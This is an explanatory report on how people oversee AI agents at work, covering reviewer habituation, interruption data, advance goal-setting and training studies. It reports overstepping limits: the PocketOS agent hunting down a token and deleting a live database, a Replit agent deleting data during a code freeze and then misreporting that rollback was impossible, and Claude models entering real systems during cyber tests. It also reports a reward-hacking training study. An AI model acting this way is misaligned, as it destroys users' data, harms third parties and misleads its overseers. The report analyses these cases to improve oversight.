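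Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality directly. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had more to approve and less to comment on, so the drop in comments doesn't show that habit was the cause. Approval did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But a reviewer who also chose the agent's tasks might have learned which ones it does well, which would make approving more of its work reasonable. An auditor would have to recheck some of the approved work to tell habit from justified trust, as with a low rejection rate.

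### Interrupting instead of approving

A person can also supervise an agent by letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Users of Claude Code seem to move towards this as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of work), compared with 5% for newer users.

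Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and it may well be. But interruptions would increase somewhat anyway, because a user who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting. Not every interruption catches an error, either. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody planted errors in these sessions, so we can't tell from the data how many errors users missed.

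Interrupting an agent works best when a job takes a while and people can undo its results, as they often can with code. But a payment may be complete before the clerk has read the supplier's name. Of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's platform for software developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. However, nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't see all of its customers' systems. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones.

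The agent can do some of this work by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent misled by a fraudster may not stop at all.

### Careful checks that miss the error

Some reviewers check agents' work carefully and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on coding tasks, some of which contained silent defects, meaning faults that cause no obvious failure. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely.

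The paper therefore separates how well people believe they are overseeing an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether their oversight works. An employer has to judge its reviewers by comparing their decisions with the right answers, not by their confidence or how long they take.

The clerk in the invoice fraud could have failed in this way. The agent had already changed the supplier's record, so comparing the invoice with it would have made the clerk more confident in the payment. Only checking the record's history or phoning the supplier would have revealed the fraud.

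*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. Testing in advance can't cover everything, because an agent chooses its own steps and nobody can list them all. The paper concludes that people need to assess what an agent is doing while it works. This would have helped the clerk only if someone had been watching when the agent edited the record, which probably took less than a second.

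Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute, studied how scientists oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory. Their paper, *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), describes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and "steering", which means setting its task, permissions and working conditions before it starts. The researchers consider all three necessary but limited. In the invoice case, an audit would have explained the loss only after the money had gone. Steering could have prevented it, but only if the designer had foreseen that an email might lead the agent to change a record.

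*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies in which people verify outputs in made-up tasks. A clerk who has dealt with the same suppliers for years might notice errors that a paid tester wouldn't, but the clerk also has a phone ringing and another hundred invoices waiting. The exact percentages from these studies may therefore not apply to a finance office, but an employer has no evidence that its own reviewers catch nearly everything unless it has tested them.

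### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out what effective oversight requires in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they would judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that standard, appointing a reviewer achieves nothing unless the reviewer prevents or lessens harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

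The human, technical and organisational factors they describe include five things that an individual reviewer needs. Applied to the clerk and the invoice agent, they suggest who would have to provide each one:

| Condition | What it means for the clerk | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Recognising a suspicious invoice and the agent's typical errors | The organisation, through hiring and training, and the clerk, through practice |
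| Information | Seeing the invoice, the order and any recent change to the bank account | The designer, and the developer if the agent doesn't record its actions |
| Authority | Being able to hold a payment without asking anyone | The organisation, and the designer, who has to provide the button |
| Time | Having enough minutes for each invoice | The organisation, through staffing, and the designer, by sending fewer invoices |
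| Motive | Having a reason to look closely at the last invoice of the day | The organisation and the clerk |

The clerk has some control over ability and motive but little over the other conditions. Meeting one condition well also doesn't make up for the lack of another, so ten minutes per invoice won't help if the screen doesn't show that the account has changed.

Motive is the easiest condition to neglect, because managers may assume that any decent employee has it. A clerk who skips a check is certain to save a minute, while any loss falls on the company and may never be traced to the clerk. Skipping the check can therefore be a sensible choice for the clerk, with no bias or laziness involved. Threatening punishment might make skipping less appealing, but it would also discourage the clerk from admitting mistakes.

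Planting errors may be a better method. Airport security inserts images of weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A company could mix a few false invoices into each week's work, block their payment, and show the clerk which ones went unnoticed. The clerk would have errors to look for even when there are few real ones, and management would learn what share of errors its review process catches. The false invoices have to vary, or the clerk will only learn to recognise them.

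Gaube and colleagues also suggest several layers of oversight, in which one person checks individual outputs while others study the system's behaviour over time or enforce the rules. A clerk who sees one supplier with a new account may not suspect a problem, but someone looking at the whole month's records might notice that the agent had changed the bank details of five suppliers in a week. Their paper presents a framework without testing it, so it doesn't show how much detection improves when a company meets all the conditions.

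### How many wrong invoices get through

A worked example shows what these detection rates could mean over a day. It rests on several assumptions:

- The agent prepares 400 invoices a day and 2% of them are wrong, which makes eight.
- One clerk reviews them in a seven-hour day.
- The clerk finds the same share of wrong invoices as the managers in Wiles and colleagues' subgroup found of the errors in their documents, which was 37% with the "AI tool" label and about 30% with "AI employee".
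- The clerk corrects everything they find, and nobody else catches the rest.

The 37% and 30% figures may be optimistic for invoices. The managers' documents all contained errors, whereas 98% of the clerk's invoices are fine, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

In the alternative arrangement, a rule selects the riskiest tenth of the invoices, and the clerk reads only those 40. For the table, we assume that a good rule puts 60% of the wrong invoices into that tenth, and that a clerk with more time might find 80% of those. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

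| What the clerk reviews | Wrong invoices in the pile | Share found | Caught per day | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, labelled as a tool's work | 8 | 37% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| All 400, labelled as an AI employee's work | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| The riskiest 40, with better detection | 4.8 | 80% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| The riskiest 40, with no better detection | 4.8 | 37% | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| A random 40, with better detection | 0.8 | 80% | 0.6 | 7.4 |

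Because of the label, reviewers miss about one more incorrect invoice every two days, or 140 over a year of 250 working days. The label is worth changing because doing so is nearly free, but reviewers would still miss five incorrect invoices a day.

The extra requests for a second reviewer could cancel out the label's effect. Suppose that every request leads to a full second review, and that the colleague finds 37% of the errors the first reviewer missed. With the "tool" label, half of the work gets a second review, and the two people together find about 49% of the errors. With the "employee" label, the first reviewer finds fewer errors but passes on 72% of the work, and the total is again about 49%. The additional reviews would take more of the colleague's time. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer doesn't overlook the same difficult errors, or skim the work because someone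 has already checked it.

Reviewing only the riskiest tenth of invoices gives the clerk ten and a half minutes for each one instead of about one minute. Whether this catches more errors depends on both the clerk and the rule that selects the invoices. A full review catches 37% of the wrong invoices, so the share of wrong invoices that the rule selects, multiplied by the share of those that the clerk finds, has to exceed 37%. If the rule selects 60% of the wrong invoices, the clerk must find at least 62% of those. If it selects only a third, the clerk will catch fewer errors than in a full review, even if they find every wrong invoice selected.

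Some errors cost far more than others, so counting them understates the case for reviewing selectively. If seven of the day's wrong invoices are £200 overpayments and the eighth is the £40,000 fraud, the fraud accounts for 97% of the money at risk. A rule that reliably sends the fraud to a clerk who has ten minutes to check it could be worth having even if the other seven errors get through.

The clerk can't write that rule alone. The designer has to decide what counts as risky, and should send the clerk a few invoices from outside the riskiest tenth to check what the rule misses. Nobody will read most of the other 360 invoices before they are paid, so the company will rely on the limits it has placed on the agent to keep any error among them small.

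## Whether goals and access limits set in advance prevent harm

Any limit that keeps an error in those 360 unread invoices small has to be set before the agent starts. Such limits are the most dependable protection for work that nobody reads, but they can fail. In several of the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026, somebody wrongly believed that a limit was in place.

### The case for deciding in advance

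*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for overseeing an agent before it acts. It starts with the problem of relying on reactions to the agent's behaviour. If a person checks every action, the agent no longer works by itself, which was the reason for having one, but if they only review the general pattern from time to time, the harm may be done before the pattern shows.

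The main example is an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. It deals with dozens of items an hour and turns down meetings for sensible reasons, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students. Each refusal is defensible, but the group leader would never have agreed to all of them together.

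A human secretary would probably have known that students come first, after a few months of working in the department. An agent can't be relied on to pick this up, so the group leader has to write it down. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a "normative agenda" and say that it usually has four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, these might be:

- Purposes, including which one wins when two conflict. The agent should protect time for writing, but not at the expense of students.
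- Authorisation boundaries, which cover the actions, data and people that are off limits. The agent may decline a meeting but may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- Considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case. The group leader is responsible for the students' progress and has promised some collaborators confidentiality.
- Escalation triggers, which tell the agent when to hand a case back. If it is about to refuse the same student twice, it should ask.

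Nobody could write a complete agenda at the first attempt, and Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to. The group leader writes down what they can, reviews what the agent did, and revises the document. After reading a week of the agent's refusals, for example, the leader might discover that the agenda never included the priority of students. Advance oversight therefore still needs someone to check the results, and its triggers determine when a person steps in while the agent is working.

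### Why whoever delegates still has to answer

Suppose a group leader carefully sets an agent's goals and access limits in advance, but the agent still leaks a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if they had a chance, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. On his account, the leader is not answerable for the leak.

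Baum and colleagues disagree, following earlier work by Kiener. They argue that the leader had no chance to stop this particular leak but could have taken precautions against leaks in general beforehand, and that taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking. Somebody whose role includes guarding against a type of harm therefore has to answer for it when it happens, whether or not they were at fault, which Baum and colleagues call "strict moral answerability".

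This is milder than it sounds, because answering for something isn't the same as taking the blame. The leader owes the collaborator an explanation, which might be that the agenda was reasonable, or that it had a gap nobody could fairly have expected the leader to notice. Blame is appropriate only if neither is true. A company could use the same distinction by requiring an agent's owner to explain every serious error but considering discipline only when the explanation fails. The clerk in the £40,000 fraud had no say in the agent's permissions, so the argument from earlier precautions applies much more to the designer and to management.

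If the leader's agenda was sound but the software didn't follow it, the provider is answerable. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out, so the leader and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Neither the designer nor the developer can avoid explaining an agent's access by blaming the other.

Baum and colleagues' account covers one person supervising one or more agents. They say it would need further work before it applied to several people sharing oversight or to an institution that delegates, and most human-AI teams involve both. They also accept that a company could produce agendas and inspection records without anyone exercising control. They reply that the records at least make this easier to detect, but that is true only if somebody outside the team reads them.

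### Goals that reward the wrong thing

The secretary agent can go wrong even with perfect access rights, because refusing meetings is within its authority. Suppose the group leader judges it by how many hours a week stay free for research. Refusing any meeting, including one with a student, increases those hours, and a more capable agent would find more meetings to refuse.

Adding student meetings to the measure would help with students, but the measure would still leave out anything else that nobody had thought of. The designer can find some of these omissions before launch by asking how the agent could score well while doing the job badly, which is easy to answer for the diary.

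Goals that an agent can't reach by permitted means are also dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside organisations that test its models to confirm that a task is solvable before they set it. Agents often look for a workaround when a task can't be completed. An IT support agent whose goal is to resolve every ticket should therefore be allowed to report, without penalty, that it couldn't resolve one.

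### The PocketOS deletion

The other common mistake is to give an agent more access than its task needs, as the company did when it let the invoice agent edit bank details. On 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*), PocketOS, a small software company, discovered that its agent had access nobody there knew about.

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the service, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

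To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it could also delete databases. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database and, apparently, the backups were gone.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

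Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which matches Crane's on the command but differs on some other details. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment (such as staging), but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups, but it had only made them look unavailable, and Railway kept separate disaster backups as well. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

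When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model asked to explain its behaviour will generate a plausible explanation from the session record, but that explanation may not identify the real cause. The command and the token are better evidence, and neither side disputes them.

Four parties contributed something:

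| Party | Contribution | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no usable backup of its own from the past three months | Keep live credentials out of the agent's reach, and copy the data to a second supplier |
| The configuration, meaning Cursor and the project's rules | Told the agent in writing not to run destructive commands, which didn't stop it | Make the software block such commands until a person approves |
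| Railway, the infrastructure supplier | Deleted the database at once, with no confirmation, and made it easy to create a token with too much power | Delay deletions, and show what each token can do |
| The model | Guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy, and used a token that nobody had given it for the job | Stop and ask |

A narrower token alone might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab lists ways to restrict tokens by place, such as a project or an environment, but not by type of action. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a token for the live environment, and that token might still have been able to delete the live database. Crane asks for tokens that can also be restricted by operation, which would have blocked the command.

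Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented this deletion, as long as no other file contained a token. The deletion also wouldn't have happened if the model had behaved better, but PocketOS had no way to guarantee that.

A delay before deletions became permanent would most reliably have prevented the loss. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. A delay works whether a deletion comes from a model's mistake, a stolen token or a tired engineer, without anyone having to predict the cause. Railway, the only company that could add this delay, has since done so. The best PocketOS could have done alone was to keep a recent copy of its data somewhere else.

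The invoice company could use the same idea and hold every first payment to a new account for a day. A hold wouldn't help with a leaked document, because nobody can make the recipient forget its contents.

Written instructions had failed in much the same way the year before. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so instructions for recovering from an error should never rely on what the agent that made it says.

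### When the company blames the settings

Similar incidents at larger companies have led to arguments about whether the agent was to blame. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending was disrupted in one region for 13 hours. Two months later, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon called this user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

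Both explanations can be right, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. The explanation a company accepts still matters because it determines what the company fixes. If the company blames user error, it will correct the engineer's permissions but may never investigate why its agent chose deletion as a repair.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The next day, outside specialists said that organisations need better operational controls and tighter management of identities and access, as Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls,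 Experts Say*.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it added a fourth incident and withdrew its earlier explanation. An outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They also weren't told which systems were part of the exercise, and they were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

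But the models' conduct was also at fault. Anthropic found that they tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to risk harm in order to finish the task. To check this, its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. The models responded quite differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
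- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised that the systems were real. In most of the reruns it continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Clearly stating what was off limits would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but might have done little for Mythos 5. The person writing an agent's instructions can't tell from the text alone which kind of model they are dealing with.

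Anthropic also regretted drawing strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what it wrote. That is a good reason to be careful with the PocketOS agent's confession.

The company thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Failure to isolate the tests can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, given a separate case at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

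All of this happened in exercises that switched off safeguards and asked a model to break into something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, the PocketOS agent, like an invoice agent, had no such task, and it still searched for a credential and took a destructive step to finish a small job.

Two of the precautions that Anthropic now asks of its testing partners would suit any office. One is to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the agent's environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the description is wrong, the agent has been misinformed and still hasn't been told to stay offline. The other is to verify the limit before each test. At the invoice company, someone could log in with the agent's credentials once a month and try to change a supplier's bank details. If the change goes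 through, the company knows the limit doesn't work and can fix it before a fraudster takes advantage.

### An agent with a colleague's access

An agent can also cause trouble without crossing any limit. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* describes an agent that more than 20 teams could give the same access as a colleague. It worked in their chats, documents and bug trackers, where it could act without being asked. An administrator in each team chose which folders and documents it could open by default. Researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

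The designers had thought about privacy. People had to sign a consent form before the agent joined their team, they could tag a message to keep the agent from reading it, and what they told it in private stayed out of its group conversations. Most of the problems that the interviewees described came from things the agent was allowed to do:

- One person had a half-finished poster in the team's folder and mentioned in the chat that it was going well. The agent posted the link for everyone.
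- The agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, apparently unaware that executives don't fix them.
- It treated differences between versions of a document as mistakes and left so many comments that several developers lost part of a morning to them.
- When someone asked for help in a chat and the agent replied, colleagues assumed that the matter was in hand. Sometimes the agent's reply was no help at all.

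The last of these is the most worrying for safety. When a clerk posts "has anyone seen this account before?", a person needs to look, and a cheerful answer from an agent could make that less likely.

Permissions are a poor tool for preventing such problems. The poster's owner wanted the team to see it, but not yet, and a folder setting can't record that. Tightening the rules also made the agent less useful. It couldn't use anything from private conversations when it acted in the group, whereas good project managers act on what people tell them in confidence without repeating it.

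Teams could restrict whom the agent messaged privately, but this limit failed on one team, where an interviewee didn't remember anyone agreeing to be messaged. The researchers point out that the setting depended on how an administrator configured and explained it. People also set their own limits by moving sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't see. This protects the discussions but leaves the agent with less information than its designer assumed it would have.

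The agent also had successes. When a technical lead asked for a good design document, it found one that had been lost in the chat for a month. It also found a fault without being asked, by a route that one interviewee thought no human would have tried, so the freedom that caused much of the trouble had benefits too. The researchers recommend giving agents their own type of permission, separate from a human's, with a simple way to undo their actions. One interviewee said the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," and the researchers also recommend starting an agent with little freedom and extending it as the agent proves reliable.

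Seventeen interviews can't show how often any of this happens, and the researchers chose people with a range of opinions, not a representative sample. The developers co-wrote the paper, although they saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. The study is valuable because it covers real teams doing real work, and problems that a careful designer had not foreseen. Most became visible within weeks to anyone who asked the team, which strongly supports the inspection stage that Baum and colleagues describe.

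### How much of the duty belongs to developers

A team designer can decide what an agent can access but can't retrain its underlying model. If the model tends to guess, or to keep going when it should stop, the cause is probably its training, which customers never see. Developers would therefore have to share responsibility for safe use, however carefully a workplace sets up its agents.

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence that a model can learn harmful behaviour from flawed training exercises. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of exercises in which models could earn a high score by cheating. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to take potentially harmful actions to do so. In simulations it attacked outside systems and behaved worse than it had before this training. When the company reviewed the exercises it was using for its real models in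 the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. It doesn't claim that these problems explain everything, and it found no single cause for the way Mythos 5 reasoned.

Developers can also reduce the risk. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A safeguard that fails 30% of the time is still too unreliable to depend on, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

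Defenders of narrow access can reply that it limits the damage whatever the model does. Suppose, using invented figures, that the invoice agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and makes a serious error on one in 10,000. If each of those five errors can cost £40,000, the company stands to lose £200,000 a year. A developer who halves the error rate saves it £100,000. A designer who spends an afternoon capping the damage at £1,000 an error saves it £195,000.

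Narrow access works for invoices because the agent needs very little access to do its job. An agent that repairs live software needs more, and the more useful the job, the more often it will need broader access. Narrow access also doesn't prevent harm within the permitted range, such as the refused students or the vice-president's 16 bugs.

The reply also depends on the limits being where the designer thinks they are. PocketOS and Anthropic both believed in limits that didn't exist. A model that stops when it meets something unexpected will often leave such a gap alone, while one that searches for a way round will tend to find it and may act fast enough to use it before anybody knows. The designer's limits are therefore more effective with a well-behaved model, so it makes little sense to treat limits and good model behaviour as alternatives.

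Only developers can train models to stop and ask, test whether they do, and build approval steps that the model can't bypass, so that responsibility is theirs. Suppliers such as Railway, which make neither the agent nor the model, are responsible for giving customers a way to undo what an agent does. A designer who leaves a live token in a shared file is still responsible for that mistake, since on Baum and colleagues' account each party is fully responsible for its own precautions.

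Developers should also tell their customers plainly what a model tends to get wrong. Before the incidents came to light, Anthropic had reported milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' test results. A team designer who read them could have learned that a model might take risks to finish a task. But many of the people who set up agents, or work beside them, don't yet know enough to use that information when deciding which access tokens and folders to give an agent.

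## Whether training prepares staff to supervise agents

Training staff to supervise an agent can mean three things. The clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments might learn to operate the agent, which includes giving it work, reading its screen and stopping it. The clerk might learn to judge when its output is wrong. Or the clerk might stay in practice at matching invoices by hand, which helps in judging the agent's work and is essential when the agent is off.

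A course on the first won't necessarily do anything for the other two, and each needs something from a different party:

| What the clerk learns | Who has to provide it | What the clerk owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the agent | The developer documents the product, and the designer explains how the company has set it up | Learn the controls, including the stop button, and give the agent only the jobs it is meant for |
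| Judging when it is wrong | The designer collects the agent's real errors, and the organisation pays for time to practise on them | Practise seriously, and say which errors are still hard to spot |
| Doing the work without it | The organisation sets aside the hours | Practise unaided, and tell a manager if the skill is slipping |

### Lessons on an AI's mistakes

People can learn to judge an AI better by practising on cases that it gets wrong. For *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote software that looked for types of case in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. Each type became a short lesson. The learner tried an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and read a general rule about such cases. Learners repeated any lesson they got wrong.

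In one task, people judged whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light. People who had the AI's help but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. People who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time. Each group had about 50 people, and each person judged 20 photos. Another group practised with feedback but never saw the general rules, and its smaller gain could have been chance.

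The lessons made no difference in a second task, which used multiple-choice exam questions. The AI was much better than people at these (73% against 53%), and its explanations often showed when it was unsure. Mozannar and colleagues think this is why the lessons didn't help. The invoice team's work may be more like the traffic-light task, because the agent compares figures well while the clerk knows the suppliers. But an update to the model can change which mistakes the agent makes, so the designer would have to keep rewriting the lessons.

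Most staff are more likely to get a general course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

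Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 28 points lower on those. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so we can't tell whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. But the trained doctors were still vulnerable to the problem the course was supposed to address, and most clerks will get far less training than they did.

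Showing extra information on the screen helped similar doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

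The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either one might account for most of the effect. Staff could also come to trust the rating too much. If all three models accept a forged invoice, the clerk will see a green light next to it. Even so, the result suggests that training works better with a well-designed screen, which the clerk can't provide.

Training can also change how people question an AI. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Sixty people did survival exercises before and after a lesson on prompting, each time producing a ranking alone and then making a final decision with an AI assistant. After the lesson, the AI copied people's mistaken rankings less often, but their errors still affected its advice. A clerk who asks "does this match the order?"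 will probably get a better check than one who asks "this is fine, isn't it?", but not a fully independent one.

### How much it helps to know the work

Knowing the job offers some protection against bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on decisions about tutoring. When an AI's label was wrong, tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for laypeople.

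Experience made a bigger difference in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

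Very experienced radiologists were therefore still wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. But they caught over twice as many of its errors as beginners did, a larger difference than any of the courses or lessons produced. The comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers can't randomly assign people 20 years' experience. It still gives companies a good reason to want reviewers who know the work, but staff may have fewer chances to learn that work once an agent does most of it.

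### A map of what could go wrong

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to anticipate such problems across many jobs. They used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to write 8,356 scenarios of what might happen if agents took part in 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. They then sorted these scenarios, together with some real incidents, into categories.

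Agents' erroneous actions were the largest category, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios. "Capability erosion" came second with 21.3%, or 1,782 scenarios, and in 97% of those the agent assisted a worker instead of replacing one. In most of the capability erosion scenarios (1,420), workers stopped questioning or checking what the agent produced, or lost the ability to judge it for themselves, rather than losing a manual skill.

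These percentages describe scenarios written by a language model, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the harms occur. The prompt included an instruction to consider how people interact with agents, so scenarios about over-reliance were likely. The 97% also follows partly from the definitions. If an agent does the whole task, the scenario no longer has a worker whose skills could fade, although in a real office the person who used to do the task would get out of practice too.

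Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. The paper reports a sample of 450 scenarios, but workers in the same occupation rated the same ten, so there were probably about 100 different scenarios, each with several ratings. A second language model rated all 8,356 scenarios, and its ratings were higher overall.

Plausible scenarios help managers list risks, particularly slow harms that may never appear in an incident database. Finding out whether people really lose skills this way requires measuring their skills.

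### Measured effects on skill

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of patients a few months afterwards, when they worked without it.

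*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign that AI can erode existing skills. But the colonoscopy study compared two periods, not randomly chosen groups of doctors, and critics pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Tired doctors might have missed more adenomas even without losing skill.

Randomised experiments have mostly measured how well people learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everybody took a quiz without AI.

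The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper gives 17%, and Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which someone reviewing an agent's code has to do.

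Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The seven people who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which leave a person even less to think about.

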